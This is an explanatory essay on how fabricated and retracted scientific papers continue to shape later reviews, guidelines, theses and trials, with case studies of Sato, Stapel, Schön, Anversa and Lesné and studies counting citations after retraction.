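# How fraudulent papers go on affecting research after they are exposed

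## How a false result gets into other research

Scientific fraud means deliberately inventing or distorting research results. When someone exposes it, the journal usually publishes a notice against the paper. By then other researchers may have spent years citing the paper, averaging its numbers into their own and planning experiments around its findings, and most of that later work is left uncorrected. Evidence of this damage comes from university inquiries, citation records and recalculations of the affected averages. Much of it concerns medicine, where a paper's influence on patient care is fairly well documented.

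Suppose a doctor invents a trial of a bone drug in 400 stroke patients and publishes a paper reporting that the drug halved the number of broken hips. Two years later a research team averages the results of every trial of the drug, including the invented one, and finds a result in the drug's favour. A medical society reads the team's review and recommends the drug after a stroke. A doctoral student spends four years on a thesis about why the drug works so well in stroke patients, and a hospital abroad starts a trial to test whether it also helps people with Parkinson's disease. Everyone but the first doctor has acted honestly, and some have never opened the original paper.

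### The basic terms

Fabrication means inventing data or results, as the doctor did here. Falsification means altering real ones, for example by removing patients who did badly. US rules for federally funded health research count both as misconduct, along with plagiarism, but not honest error (Office of Research Integrity, *Guidance on Honest Error*, 2025).

A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The paper usually stays readable. In *Scientific Misconduct*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) tells journals to keep it public, to label the abstract, full text and PDF as retracted, and to link the paper and the notice to each other. An expression of concern is a weaker warning that a paper may be unreliable. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, issued separate guidance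 on these warnings in 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, editors should publish one when the doubts are credible but there is too little information to decide on a retraction, or when a decision will take several months. Some of these warnings become permanent. Journals also apply them inconsistently, according to a commentary in BMJ Group's *Beyond retractions*.

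The research team in the example wrote a systematic review, which uses a stated method to search for all studies on a question. The team then used a meta-analysis to combine the results of several studies into one weighted average, called the pooled effect. In the simplest version, a study that reports an effect θ with standard error s gets the weight w = 1/s², and the pooled effect is the sum of all the w × θ divided by the sum of all the w. More precise studies therefore count for more. A fabricator can give a false result more weight by inventing more patients, which makes the standard error smaller.

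Researchers often express a treatment's effect as a risk ratio, the risk of an outcome in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group, with 1 meaning no difference. They report it with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. In 2005 the Japanese researcher Yoshihiro Sato and colleagues published a trial of folate and vitamin B12 after stroke. They reported broken hips in 6 of 314 treated patients and 27 of 314 in the comparison group, a risk ratio of 0.22. The journal retracted the trial in 2016. *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers* (Avenell, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) followed this trial and eleven others by the same group through the medical literature.

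A clinical guideline, finally, is a document that recommends treatments to doctors, usually on the basis of systematic reviews.

### The routes, and what a citation count misses

A dependent paper is a paper, thesis, review or guideline whose conclusions rest partly on an earlier paper. Listing everything that cites a fraudulent paper is an imperfect way to find its dependent papers, because the list includes papers that don't rely on the fraud and omits several kinds that do.

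Not every paper that cites a fraudulent paper relies on it. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* points out that some authors cite a retracted paper only to explain why they left it out, or to discuss the retraction itself. Few citations are this careful. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found that 5.4% of the biomedical passages citing a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction. But an author who doesn't know that a paper is fraudulent may still cite it only in passing, for a point the argument doesn't need. Fu, Schneider and Blake (2021), in *Finding Keystone Citations for Constructing Validity Chains among Research Papers*, use the term "keystone citation" for a citation on which the validity of the citing paper depends. Somebody has to read the papers to find these citations, and Fu and Schneider (2020), in *Towards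 knowledge maintenance in scientific digital libraries with keystone citations*, noted that no auditing process existed to do it.

Avenell and colleagues found that Sato's twelve trials had been cited 1,158 times by August 2016. They assessed 32 of the citing reviews and guidelines individually, asking whether the findings would change without Sato's data. They judged a change likely for 13 and unlikely for 11, and could not tell for the other 8. The citation count was a poor guide to how many conclusions depended on the trials, although nobody assessed most of the other citing papers.

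A review that pools a fraudulent trial's numbers depends on the trial more than a paper that only cites it for support, and a citation search finds most such reviews. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, used these searches to show that 312 of 1,330 retracted trials had entered the calculations of 847 systematic reviews. The worst-affected reviews had informed 157 guideline documents. A citation search also finds reviews that mention a trial without using its data, and four of the reviews that cited Sato's trials kept the data out of their analyses. Xu and colleagues warn that a search can also miss pooled trials, because some reviews list the studies they pooled only in a supplementary file.

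Guidelines are even harder to trace because bibliographic databases index them poorly. Avenell and colleagues found some only through linked journal articles or in their own files. Guidelines also tend to cite a review rather than the trials it includes. For the claim that vitamin K prevents fractures, the 2011 Japanese osteoporosis guideline cited only a 2006 meta-analysis, whose favourable result came largely from three of Sato's trials. A list of papers citing Sato would include the meta-analysis but not the guideline.

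Researchers disagree about how often errors spread indirectly like this. Van der Vet and Nijveen studied one retracted laboratory paper and argued that indirect citations did not spread the misconduct. Avenell and colleagues replied that clinical trials are different because reviews and guidelines exist to pass their results on, and the vitamin K case supports them. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study that also found indirect dependence on a single retracted paper: of 161 papers one step removed from it, 23 relied on its information without citing it. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) adds that the link to the retracted paper becomes harder to identify with each further step. These studies don't establish a general rate, but they show that a search limited to direct citations will miss papers that depend on the retracted work.

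Someone can also adopt a detail of a fraudulent study's method, such as a drug dose. Three of Sato's trials tested the bone drug risedronate at 2.5 mg a day. A 2007 review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cited only these trials as evidence that the dose prevents hip fractures. Regulators had approved the dose in Japan but not in the United States. The review's 2012 update included no new trials of the dose by anyone else, and described the dose as equivalent to higher ones. A doctor or trial planner who took the dose from the update would have had no reason to cite Sato.

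Sample sizes can pass on an error in a similar way. Before a trial starts, its planners have to assume how large the effect will be, because smaller effects take more patients to detect, and they often base the assumption on earlier trials. With event rates p₁ and p₂ in the two groups, a standard formula for the number of patients needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

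for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Sato's 2005 vitamin trial reported rates of 8.6% and 1.9%. A team that believed those figures would need about 170 patients per group. If the vitamins in truth lowered the risk by a fifth, the team would need about 3,800. The smaller trial would very probably miss the benefit, and its authors might conclude that there was none. A citation count registers at most one more citation here, and misses even that if the planners wrote down their reasoning only in an unpublished protocol.

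Other researchers build a whole project on the false effect. Avenell and colleagues identified eight randomised trials, with 5,154 participants in total, that were justified partly by Sato's reports. Researchers ran the largest, with 2,919 participants, partly to resolve the conflict between Sato's vitamin result and two trials that had found no such benefit, though they also had other reasons. After two years, they found no effect on osteoporotic fractures.

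These eight trials were at least published and cited their source. A doctoral project that fails because the effect never existed may produce no paper. Theses are often missing from Scopus and Web of Science, the two big subscription citation indexes, which concentrate on journals, books and conference papers. A convincing fraud can also stop research from starting. Avenell and colleagues found no trials by other groups that tested bisphosphonates, the drug class that includes risedronate, in the patients Sato claimed to have studied. They suggest that his results may have discouraged other researchers, but this is a guess about motives that citation records cannot confirm.

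The newest way for a false result to get into other research is through language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. These models learn from large collections of text that may include fraudulent papers, and many also search for papers when answering a question. Training doesn't produce a reference list, and if the developers collected a paper before it was retracted, their copy has no warning on it. When a scientist uses an answer based on that paper, a citation index records the use only if the scientist or the system names the paper.

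### Four dates

Whether anyone could have avoided relying on a fraudulent paper depends on timing. Four dates matter: when the paper was published, when someone first publicly doubted it, when it was retracted, and when the papers that relied on it were corrected. Sato's vitamin trial was published in 2005. Other researchers raised concerns about the group's work between 2004 and 2007, but the trial was not retracted until June 2016. In November 2018, Avenell and colleagues checked 68 reviews, guidelines and trials that cited the twelve Sato papers and found a published reassessment of only one, the vitamin K meta-analysis, which had been corrected that year.

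A reviewer who trusted a fraudulent trial in its first months had little reason to suspect it. Once doubts had been raised, careful reviewers could act on them, and a few did. One team left a Sato trial out of a review because of concerns going back to 2006, ten years before any retraction. A retraction should alert everyone, but databases don't always label it. By July 2019, only seven of the twelve trials were marked as retracted in both PubMed and Ovid Medline, two of the main ways of searching the medical literature.

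Studies also differ in when they start counting post-retraction citations, which are citations made after the cited paper was retracted. Because a journal can take months to publish a manuscript, Hsiao and Schneider count only citations from after the calendar year of the retraction. Other researchers start counting one month or six months after the retraction. A shorter wait includes more citations by authors who had finished writing before the retraction notice came out.

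Journals long had no clear duty to act when a review they had published relied on a retracted paper. The 2025 guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) gives them a clearer basis for doing so. According to *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* in Science Editor, the criteria for retraction now include systematic reviews and meta-analyses whose conclusions rely on corrected or retracted content.

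### Retraction as a stand-in for fraud

Researchers who study fraud on a large scale mostly study retractions, because databases list them, but fraud and retraction overlap only in part. In its *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), COPE told editors to consider retracting a paper when its findings were clearly unreliable, whether through misconduct or through honest error such as a miscalculation. Editors could also retract for plagiarism, unethical research or results already published elsewhere, and in those cases the data may be sound. Among 1,396 retracted pharmaceutical papers in *Retracted publications in pharmacy systematic reviews*, falsification or manipulation accounted for 292 (21%). Another 27% involved errors or concerns about the science, and 40% were classed broadly as ethical misconduct.

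Retraction notices often do not make clear whether a paper was fraudulent or mistaken. Jodi Schneider, who studies the citation of retracted work, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the reasons for a retraction "often are really vague". Xu and colleagues classed 71% of the retracted trials they studied as having a data problem, but a data problem can be a fabricated patient or a spreadsheet error.

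Retraction lists also miss some frauds. Avenell and colleagues had raised concerns about 33 trials from Sato's group, and journals had retracted 27 of them by May 2019. ICMJE warns editors that they cannot assume a fraudulent author's earlier work is valid, yet much of that work stays in the literature unlabelled because nobody has checked it. Retraction counts are therefore only an approximate guide to fraud, since they leave out some frauds and include some honest errors. The difference between fraud and error matters less to someone pooling trials, because a wrong number distorts an average whatever its origin. However, a fabricator can choose the direction of the distortion, while an honest mistake may fall either way.

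Individual cases avoid some of this uncertainty because investigators have established what the author did. The table lists seven of the best-known cases, with the year an inquiry, a journal or a published analysis exposed the misconduct.

| Researcher | Field | Year of exposure | Kind of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Hendrik Schön | Condensed-matter physics | 2002 | Fabrication and falsification |
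| Scott Reuben | Anaesthesia and pain relief | 2009 | Fabrication |
| Joachim Boldt | Anaesthesia and intensive care | 2010 | Fabrication; research without ethical approval |
| Diederik Stapel | Social psychology | 2011 | Fabrication and falsification |
| Don Poldermans | Heart risk in surgery | 2011 | Fabrication; missing patient consent |
| Yoshitaka Fujii | Anaesthesia | 2012 | Fabrication |
| Yoshihiro Sato | Osteoporosis and fractures | 2016 | Fabrication, plagiarism and false authorship |

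## Theses and research programmes built on fabricated data: reports on single cases

The inquiry into Diederik Stapel gives an unusually full record of what happens to students whose supervisor invents their data. Stapel was a social psychologist who worked at the universities of Amsterdam, Groningen and finally Tilburg, where he became dean. In late August 2011, three junior researchers at Tilburg reported him to the head of their department. The three universities each appointed a committee, and the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees published their joint final report, *Falende wetenschap*, in November 2012. They examined all 137 of Stapel's publications and 18 doctoral theses he had supervised, whereas misconduct inquiries often examine only the papers someone has complained about, or a small sample.

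### How invented data got into theses

Stapel and a student would first work out a theory and an experiment together, in detail and over many conversations. The student prepared the questionnaires, the instructions and any rewards for the participants, and often drew up a table of the results the theory predicted. Stapel then put everything in his car, supposedly to take it to a school where he had contacts. He told the Tilburg committee that he dumped the materials in a container. Afterwards he took a blank questionnaire and made up the answers at his computer. A few weeks later the student received a finished data file, or sometimes only a table of averages and test results, and could begin writing.

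At Groningen the experiments were often real. Students gathered the answers, an assistant typed them in and sent the file to Stapel, and in some cases he changed the numbers before passing it on. The committees obtained both versions of some files and could see what had changed. Once, after a journal had commented on a manuscript, Stapel took the data set back for further analysis and returned it with about ten extra observations, and the data then supported all the hypotheses.

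Students had reasons to let Stapel supply their data. Collecting data is slow and dull, and students at Groningen regarded his help as a luxury. Many considered him a friend. Their second supervisors concentrated on the writing and the argument and paid little attention to the data. But when one student kept requesting the raw data, Stapel accused the student of questioning his capacities and experience, according to Times Higher Education's *Black hole at heart of star's collapse* (2011). He told a master's student who had found suspicious patterns that anyone who wanted a job there had to finish things and just write up the results.

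*Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies* (2011) reported that the interim findings of October 2011 suggested many of Stapel's students had graduated without ever running an experiment. The final report is more favourable to them. The Tilburg students whose theses included chapters based on fabricated data had also run their own studies and collected real data, but they published none of it because the results were much less interesting than the ones Stapel supplied.

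### How the committees tested each publication

The committees counted an experimental publication as fraudulent if at least one of its studies used invented or altered data, reported invented results, or described the experiment falsely on a crucial point. They counted ordinary bad practice, such as dropping experiments that hadn't worked, separately, and found a great deal of it.

Stapel gave the committees a list of the publications he remembered faking. He warned that his memory and health made the list unreliable, so the committees checked everything themselves with the help of statisticians. The older work was harder to check. The Tilburg committee had data for 38 of 46 experimental articles and the Groningen committee for 29 of 45. No data survived for the 32 publications from Amsterdam, which were the oldest.

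Where data existed, the statisticians compared them with the questionnaires and the published tables. They sorted the rows by score instead of by participant number, which could expose answers copied from one experiment into another. They also looked for missing answers, because people who fill in questionnaires by hand almost always skip something, so a file with no gaps is suspicious.

They also looked at the size of the effects. In leading journals where Stapel published, the experimental conditions explained an average of 22% of the variation in the outcome. In several of his papers, they explained 85% or 95%. With two groups of equal size, 85% would put the group averages almost five standard deviations apart, while the average gap in those journals was 0.69 standard deviations.

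The committees could run some tests using only the published article. One paper reported 24 comparisons that were supposed to show no difference, and the test statistic, F, was below 1 in all 24. If two groups truly don't differ, F falls below 1 about two times in three, so 24 in a row would happen roughly once in 10,000 tries. The committees calculated the probability and called it impossibly small.

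The committees did not conclude that there was fraud from an oddity alone. They asked the co-authors about discrepancies between the materials, the data and the article, and most had a good explanation or came from carelessness. In some cases a co-author's answer changed the committee's initial judgement. For the Amsterdam publications and 17 from Groningen, where neither data nor materials had survived, the committees spoke only of "evidence of fraud". Stapel said through his lawyer that he remembered no fraud from his Amsterdam years.

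### What they found

The figures from October 2011 still circulate alongside the final ones. They came from a preliminary report written less than two months after the committees began work. Callaway's *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* (2011) quoted Pim Levelt, chair of the Tilburg committee, as being sure that some 30 papers were fake, with more to come.

| | Interim report, October 2011 | Final report, November 2012 |
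|---|---|---|
| Publications judged fraudulent | About 30 | 55 |
| Older publications with evidence of fraud | No count yet | 10 |
| Affected theses | 14 of 21 | 10 of 18 |

Of the 55 fraudulent publications, the Tilburg committee identified 34 and the Groningen committee 21. The further ten go back as far as 1996. (A statement on the final report, University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012), put them at eleven, but the report lists ten and the committee chairs later repeated that number.)

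Between the two reports, the number of affected theses fell while the number of affected papers rose. The final count, based on a chapter-by-chapter examination, was ten theses, seven from Groningen and three from Tilburg. Three of the ten had one fraudulent chapter, four had three, and three had four. In two of the Tilburg theses, every chapter relied on invented data. The eight theses without detected fraud included some where the student had controlled the data from beginning to end, or where Stapel was only formally the supervisor.

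The usual checks had caught none of this. In a letter to *The Psychologist*, Drenth, Levelt and Noort, the three chairs, pointed out that 70 co-authors had worked on the 137 publications, many journal reviewers had assessed them, and 18 thesis committees had examined the students' work. They added that the publications were not a representative sample of social psychology and could not support conclusions about the whole field.

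### What happened to the students

The committees found that none of the students had known the data were invented or could be blamed for not knowing, so they advised the universities to let all the doctorates stand. The University of Groningen had already announced at the interim stage, in its *Diederik Stapel Report* (2011), that it would revoke none. Another student, whose defence was due on 7 October 2011, withdrew her thesis when she heard of the fraud. Stapel returned his own doctorate to the University of Amsterdam that November.

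When a university doesn't revoke a degree, the thesis stays in libraries and university repositories, where journals' retraction notices don't appear. The committees therefore asked the universities to make sure that anyone requesting one of the ten theses would learn that it was partly fraudulent, for example through a reference to the final report.

The students' articles fared worse than their degrees. Levelt said in October 2011 that the students would have to remove most of their research articles from their CVs (*Levelt: 'Fraud by Stapel shockingly high'*, in the Tilburg magazine Univers). By December 2015, journals had retracted 58 of Stapel's papers, and one of his former doctoral students had just had another paper retracted (*Diederik Stapel now has 58 retractions*, Retraction Watch, 2015). Jacques Hagenaars, who sat on the Tilburg committee, told Mare that journals either hadn't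 responded or had been very slow (*Fraud experts*). Some scholars were still citing the retracted papers years later (*Stapel nog steeds geciteerd*, Kloptdatwel, 2019).

Retraction notices could at least protect the co-authors' reputations. *Retraction 46 arrives for Diederik Stapel* (Retraction Watch, 2013) reproduced a notice stating that Stapel's co-authors were unaware of his actions and had taken no part in collecting the data. But such a notice doesn't replace the lost publication, and early-career researchers depend on publications for their next contract.

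The committees heard in interviews that former students were having difficulty renewing temporary contracts and applying for grants. A doctorate under Stapel, once a recommendation, now counted against them. The committees also expected a stigma that might last well into the students' careers. These first-hand accounts date from the year after the exposure, and the committees did not follow the students' later careers or count lost posts. The universities accepted the committees' advice to treat the injured students generously and were discussing arrangements with the students when the final report came out.

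The committees wrote that researchers outside Tilburg and Groningen had wasted much time and money trying to repeat Stapel's results or build on them. They gave no figure, and one would have been hard to obtain, because colleagues who failed to replicate his results had tended to blame their own lack of skill.

The committees listed four of Stapel's own articles and book chapters that relied partly on papers with evidence of fraud, but they did not extend the search to other authors. Miles Hewstone, an Oxford social psychologist, had worried that the fraud would undermine other findings, but when he edited a new edition of a textbook, he found no reference to Stapel in 15 chapters. He told Callaway that he expected the fraud to harm the young people who had worked with Stapel much more than the field. One textbook is weak evidence about a field, but his prediction about the young researchers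 agrees with what the committees heard.

### Schön and the molecular transistor

Stapel gave his students data he had invented. The fraud of Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, also took up the time of people who had only read his papers. In 2001 he and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had made a transistor whose working part was a layer one molecule thick. In a transistor, the voltage on one electrode, the gate, controls the current between two others. Schön reported strong control of this kind, and in a second paper, in *Science*, he extended the claim to single molecules. If true, the results would have been a large step towards electronics built from molecules.

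In 2002 a committee under the Stanford physicist Malcolm Beasley examined 24 allegations against Schön, found misconduct in 16, and cleared his co-authors. By then other laboratories had tried to make such devices, and two of them published their results in *Nano Letters* in 2003.

At Delft University of Technology, Jeong-O Lee, Cees Dekker and colleagues measured currents through similar short molecules and found no strong gate effects, which they reported in *Absence of Strong Gate Effects in Electrical Measurements on Phenylene-Based Conjugated Molecules*. At IBM, Cherie Kagan and colleagues built transistors from single molecular layers and analysed the geometry in *Evaluations and Considerations for Self-Assembled Monolayer Field-Effect Transistors*. A gate controls a current well only if its distance from the channel is small compared with the channel's length. Schön's channel was one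 molecule long, a nanometre or two, and the insulation between it and the gate was many times thicker, so the other two electrodes should have overwhelmed the gate's effect on the current.

These papers document that skilled groups spent time on the idea and got nothing like the reported effect. They don't record how many months the groups spent or whether anyone lost a job. The Beasley committee's task was to establish misconduct, and it did not investigate what other laboratories lost. The accounts of students and postdoctoral researchers struggling to repeat the work come mainly from journalism, above all Eugenie Samuel Reich's book *Plastic Fantastic* (2009), and are based on interviews. Any total for the time or money lost is therefore an estimate.

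Some research in the wider area succeeded anyway. Schön had also claimed remarkable transistors made from organic crystals, and in 2003 Vitaly Podzorov and colleagues at Rutgers University reported organic crystal transistors that worked, using a different insulating layer from the one Schön had described. Research that starts close to a false result can still find something true, so it is difficult to say how much of the time was wasted.

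The University of Konstanz later took away Schön's doctorate. *Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies* explained that the university did so for conduct unbecoming to the holder of a degree, so the decision did not depend on finding fraud in the thesis itself.

### Anversa's heart stem cells

Research that depended on Piero Anversa's work extended to patients. In 2001 Anversa, then at New York Medical College, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that bone marrow cells injected into the damaged hearts of mice had turned into new heart muscle, which filled 68% of the damaged area nine days after the injection. In 2003 his group reported that the adult heart itself contained stem cells, which they identified by a surface protein called c-kit. Textbooks had long taught that an adult heart can barely repair itself, and if doctors could grow such cells, they could treat heart failure.

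As early as 2004, two American teams reported, also in *Nature*, that they had put bone marrow cells into injured mouse hearts and found no sign that the cells became heart muscle. Work on the c-kit cells continued anyway, and a first trial in patients, SCIPIO, followed.

Roberto Bolli's team at the University of Louisville ran SCIPIO with Anversa's laboratory, which had by then moved to Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Surgeons removed a little heart tissue during bypass operations, Anversa's group grew c-kit cells from it, and doctors injected the cells back into the patients' hearts. The first report, published in *The Lancet* in 2011, covered 16 treated patients and 7 controls and described a marked improvement in how well the heart pumped. This very small trial encouraged a larger one.

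The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded CONCERT-HF, a trial that tested c-kit cells and a type of bone marrow cell, separately and together, against a placebo in patients with heart failure. Meanwhile, the evidence for c-kit cells was getting weaker. *The Lancet* attached an expression of concern to the SCIPIO report in 2014. In the same year, Jop van Berlo and colleagues reported marking c-kit cells in mice so that they could identify all the cells' descendants. The c-kit cells produced new heart muscle at a rate of about 0.03% or less.

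In October 2018 Harvard Medical School and the Brigham announced that 31 publications from Anversa's former laboratory contained falsified or fabricated data, and asked journals to retract them. Anversa, who had sued over the inquiry in 2014, denied wrongdoing. Later that month the heart institute paused the CONCERT-HF trial, saying the retraction requests had raised concerns about its scientific foundations. None of the 31 papers came from the trial itself, and its safety board had no concerns about the participants' safety. *The Lancet* retracted the SCIPIO report in 2019.

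The link between the laboratory and the pause is well documented, because the institute gave its reasons publicly. It is less certain what would have happened without the fabricated papers, because other groups had published encouraging animal work with c-kit cells, and the second cell type in CONCERT-HF didn't depend on Anversa's claims. Bolli and colleagues published the trial's results, covering 125 patients, in 2021. They found that neither cell type improved the heart's pumping, but reported some benefit in clinical events and quality of life. The patients underwent invasive procedures in a trial justified partly by unreliable work, and nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have joined a better-founded one.

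### The Lesné paper and Alzheimer's research

Researchers disagree about whether much later work depended on Sylvain Lesné's 2006 paper. Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota studied amyloid beta, the protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. They reported in *Nature* that one cluster of the protein, which they named Aβ*56, impaired memory. When they purified it from the brains of mice and injected it into young rats, the rats forgot what they had learned about a maze. The paper gave researchers a specific form of the protein to blame for memory loss, and they went on to cite the paper more than 2,000 times.

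In 2022 *Blots on a Field?*, Charles Piller's investigation for *Science*, described signs of tampering that Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, had found in the paper's images. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024 with the agreement of every author except Lesné. This case is less settled than the other three. The University of Minnesota told *Nature* that it had closed its review of two of the images without finding misconduct. Ashe accepts that someone manipulated images but maintains that the protein is real, and her laboratory published new experiments supporting that claim in 2024.

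Piller's article also contains the best-known evidence that the paper misdirected research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent almost nothing in 2006 on projects labelled with the words amyloid, oligomer (a small cluster of protein molecules) and Alzheimer's, but $287 million in 2021. The Nobel laureate Thomas Südhof told Piller that the obvious damage was wasted funding and thinking, because researchers used the results as a starting point for their own experiments.

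The spending figure is accurate, but it doesn't measure the paper's influence. Congress increased the NIH's Alzheimer's budget severalfold in those years, so many kinds of Alzheimer's research grew. The figure also includes research on every kind of amyloid cluster. William Klein's group had reported in 1998 that small clusters were toxic, and Dennis Selkoe's group reported in 2002 that they disrupted signalling in rat brains. Neither finding depended on Aβ*56, which Selkoe later looked for in human tissue and could not find.

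There is a convincing reply to the larger charge that the whole amyloid hypothesis rested on a fraud. John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the hypothesis in 1992, fourteen years before Lesné's paper. Its main support is genetic. Amyloid beta is cut from a larger protein, and mutations in the gene for that protein, or in genes involved in the cutting, cause Alzheimer's disease at an early age. People with Down's syndrome carry an extra copy of the gene for the larger protein and usually develop plaques by middle age. Drug companies were also acting on the hypothesis before 2006. A trial of a vaccine against amyloid beta stopped in January 2002 because some patients developed brain inflammation.

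The drugs that eventually reached patients also originated separately from the 2006 paper. Lecanemab grew out of research on a Swedish family with an inherited form of the disease, and it binds mainly to larger clusters than Aβ*56. In a trial of about 1,800 people, it slowed decline by 27% over 18 months compared with a placebo. Critics consider that benefit too small to matter to patients, an objection unrelated to the 2006 paper.

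Some laboratories probably did spend years and grant money looking for Aβ*56 or explaining how it worked, and the paper may have made small clusters a more fashionable subject. To estimate that loss, someone would have to read the grant applications and separate the projects that needed Aβ*56 from those that only mentioned it. The $287 million is at most a very loose upper limit on the annual cost.

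### What single cases can establish

Case reports can show in detail how one piece of research comes to depend on another. The Stapel committees could follow a data set from a student assistant's computer to a thesis chapter because they had emails and two versions of the same file, and could question the people involved. Citation indexes don't contain that information. Case reports also identify who suffered from the fraud. In the Stapel affair the students lost publications and reputation, while Stapel settled with prosecutors for 120 hours of community service and gave up benefits worth about 18 months' salary, according to Retraction Watch's *Diederik Stapel speaks*.

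Case reports can't show how often theses and research programmes are built on fabricated data. Ten of 18 theses were affected under one supervisor who insisted on handling the data himself, and it would be a mistake to apply that rate to other fraudsters' students. Famous cases are also unrepresentative. Fabricated results attract followers if they are exciting and appear in prominent journals, and journalists and committees investigate those frauds most closely. Dull frauds in minor journals may have no dependent work at all. But some successful frauds remain undiscovered. These biases have opposite effects, and a collection of cases can't show which is larger.

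Reports on single cases are also weak evidence about what would have happened without the fraud. Nobody can rerun Alzheimer's research without the 2006 paper, and measuring a fraud's effect on a whole field requires comparison with similar fields that the fraud did not affect. The Tilburg students' cases come closest to an exception, because the real data they had collected and left unpublished give some idea of what their theses would have contained if Stapel had never helped them.

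## Citations after retraction: what tracing studies found

The Stapel inquiry covered one man's publications. Researchers have used citation indexes, which cover thousands of retracted papers, to find out how often scientists still cite a paper after its retraction and whether retraction reduces citation at all.

### Counting citations and reading them

The simpler method is to count citations by date. A researcher takes a list of retracted papers, looks up when each was retracted, and downloads the records of all papers citing them from an index such as Web of Science. The researcher then compares the citations from before and after each retraction. A computer can do most of this, so the sample can be large.

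The other method is to read the sentence containing the citation and judge how the citing author used the paper. *Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) applied this method to 238 documents that cited 15 retracted Elsevier articles in 2015 and early 2016. It classed a citation as positive if the citing author treated the retracted article as legitimate earlier work and used its findings as support, negative if the author described the findings as unsound, and neutral if the author passed no judgement. Most of the citations were positive. One of the retracted articles, a management study, had falsified results, and every recent citation of it that Bar-Ilan and Halevi could read was positive.

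However, a citation's tone can be misleading. In one citation they classed as negative, the citing authors wrote only that their own method was better than the retracted one. Many researchers therefore also record whether the citing paper mentions the retraction, which is easier to check.

### How often authors mention the retraction

John Budd of the University of Missouri and his colleagues made the best-known early counts in the late 1990s. They found 235 retracted articles in the Medline database, which other papers had cited 2,034 times after the retraction. They read 299 of these citations, all from a core group of medical journals, and only 19 mentioned the retraction. Another 17 explicitly endorsed the retracted work, and the remaining 263 used it as if it were sound. Hsiao and Schneider add that in journals outside the core group, 123 of 1,594 citations mentioned the retraction,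 just under 8%.

In the early 1990s most journals existed only on paper, and a reader could easily miss a retraction notice printed in a later issue. Publishers can now stamp the word "retracted" on every page of an online paper. Even so, the 5.4% Hsiao and Schneider reported in 2022 is no better than Budd's figures.

One study started with 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed in August 2020. In a collection of sentences from about two million open-access articles, the researchers found 48,134 that cited those papers, 13,252 of them published after the calendar year of the retraction. They searched each sentence and the five on either side of it for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr", the sentence itself for the word "error", and the article for any citation of the retraction notice. Then they checked the hits by hand, because "withdrawal" may refer to a drug and "retraction" to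 a nerve cell. They counted 722 sentences, in 430 papers, as acknowledging the retraction. If an article mentioned the retraction once, they counted every citation of the retracted paper in that article.

The method would count an author as not acknowledging the retraction if they called the paper "discredited" but used none of the search words and did not cite the notice. Some authors probably did this, but the result would change much only if a great many did.

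The later citations were also very uneven. Half of the retracted papers had at most two citations after the year of retraction, and three quarters had at most six, but one had 844. Most citing sentences appeared in introductions and discussions, both before and after retraction. The share in methods sections fell from 7.3% to 5.1%, and in results sections from 11.4% to 9.0%. Hsiao and Schneider conclude that retraction didn't change how authors used the papers. The small shift, though, suggests that slightly fewer authors were working with the retracted methods or data, and that more of the remaining citations supplied background.

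Acknowledgement is more common in famous cases. The table gives figures that Hsiao and Schneider collected from earlier studies.

| Retracted work | Citations examined | Share mentioning the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| Papers by John Darsee, a heart researcher who fabricated data | 298 | 5.7% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16.0% |
| 20 papers by Scott Reuben | About 270 | 25.8% |
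| Two Covid-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Andrew Wakefield's vaccine paper, citations from 2011 to 2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

### An omega-3 trial followed for eleven years

In 2005 the journal *Chest* published a trial of omega-3 fatty acids in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes breathing steadily harder. The paper reported that the supplement reduced signs of inflammation. The journal retracted the paper in 2008 because the data were false.

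Jodi Schneider's team followed the trial's citations through 2019 and, according to Lab Manager's *Retracted research papers*, found 148 papers that cited it directly and 2,542 that cited those papers. They could read the relevant passages in 112 direct citations from after the retraction, so at least three quarters of the direct citations came after it. Of those 112, 107 did not mention the retraction. Of those 107, 44 described the trial in some detail, so their readers learned the false findings without having to open the original. The 23 papers mentioned earlier, which used a retracted paper's information without citing it, also trace back to this trial.

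One likely reason the paper was cited for so long is that it was the only published randomised trial of omega-3 supplements in COPD, so researchers who wanted to support the treatment had no other trial to cite. Poor labelling may also have contributed. When Schneider's team tested eight databases in 2020, only one consistently linked the record of the retraction notice to the notice's full text.

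The team chose this trial because authors were still citing it, so its citations can't show how long a typical retracted paper stays in use. But 96% of citing authors didn't mention the retraction, close to the 95% in Hsiao and Schneider's much larger sample.

### Four notorious authors

Psychologists still cite Diederik Stapel, even though his fraud was front-page news. Luis Morís Fernández and Miguel Vadillo, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, checked 20 of his frequently cited retracted articles for citations made at least a year after retraction. Kloptdatwel reports that they found 102, of which 80 were positive, 9 neutral and 13 negative. By 2018 the number had fallen to seven for the year, six of them positive. The newspaper de Volkskrant later counted more than 115 references to his disputed work in five years, according to Univers' *Fraudulent research Diederik Stapel still often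 cited*. The two counts may not cover the same publications, so they don't show that citations have increased.

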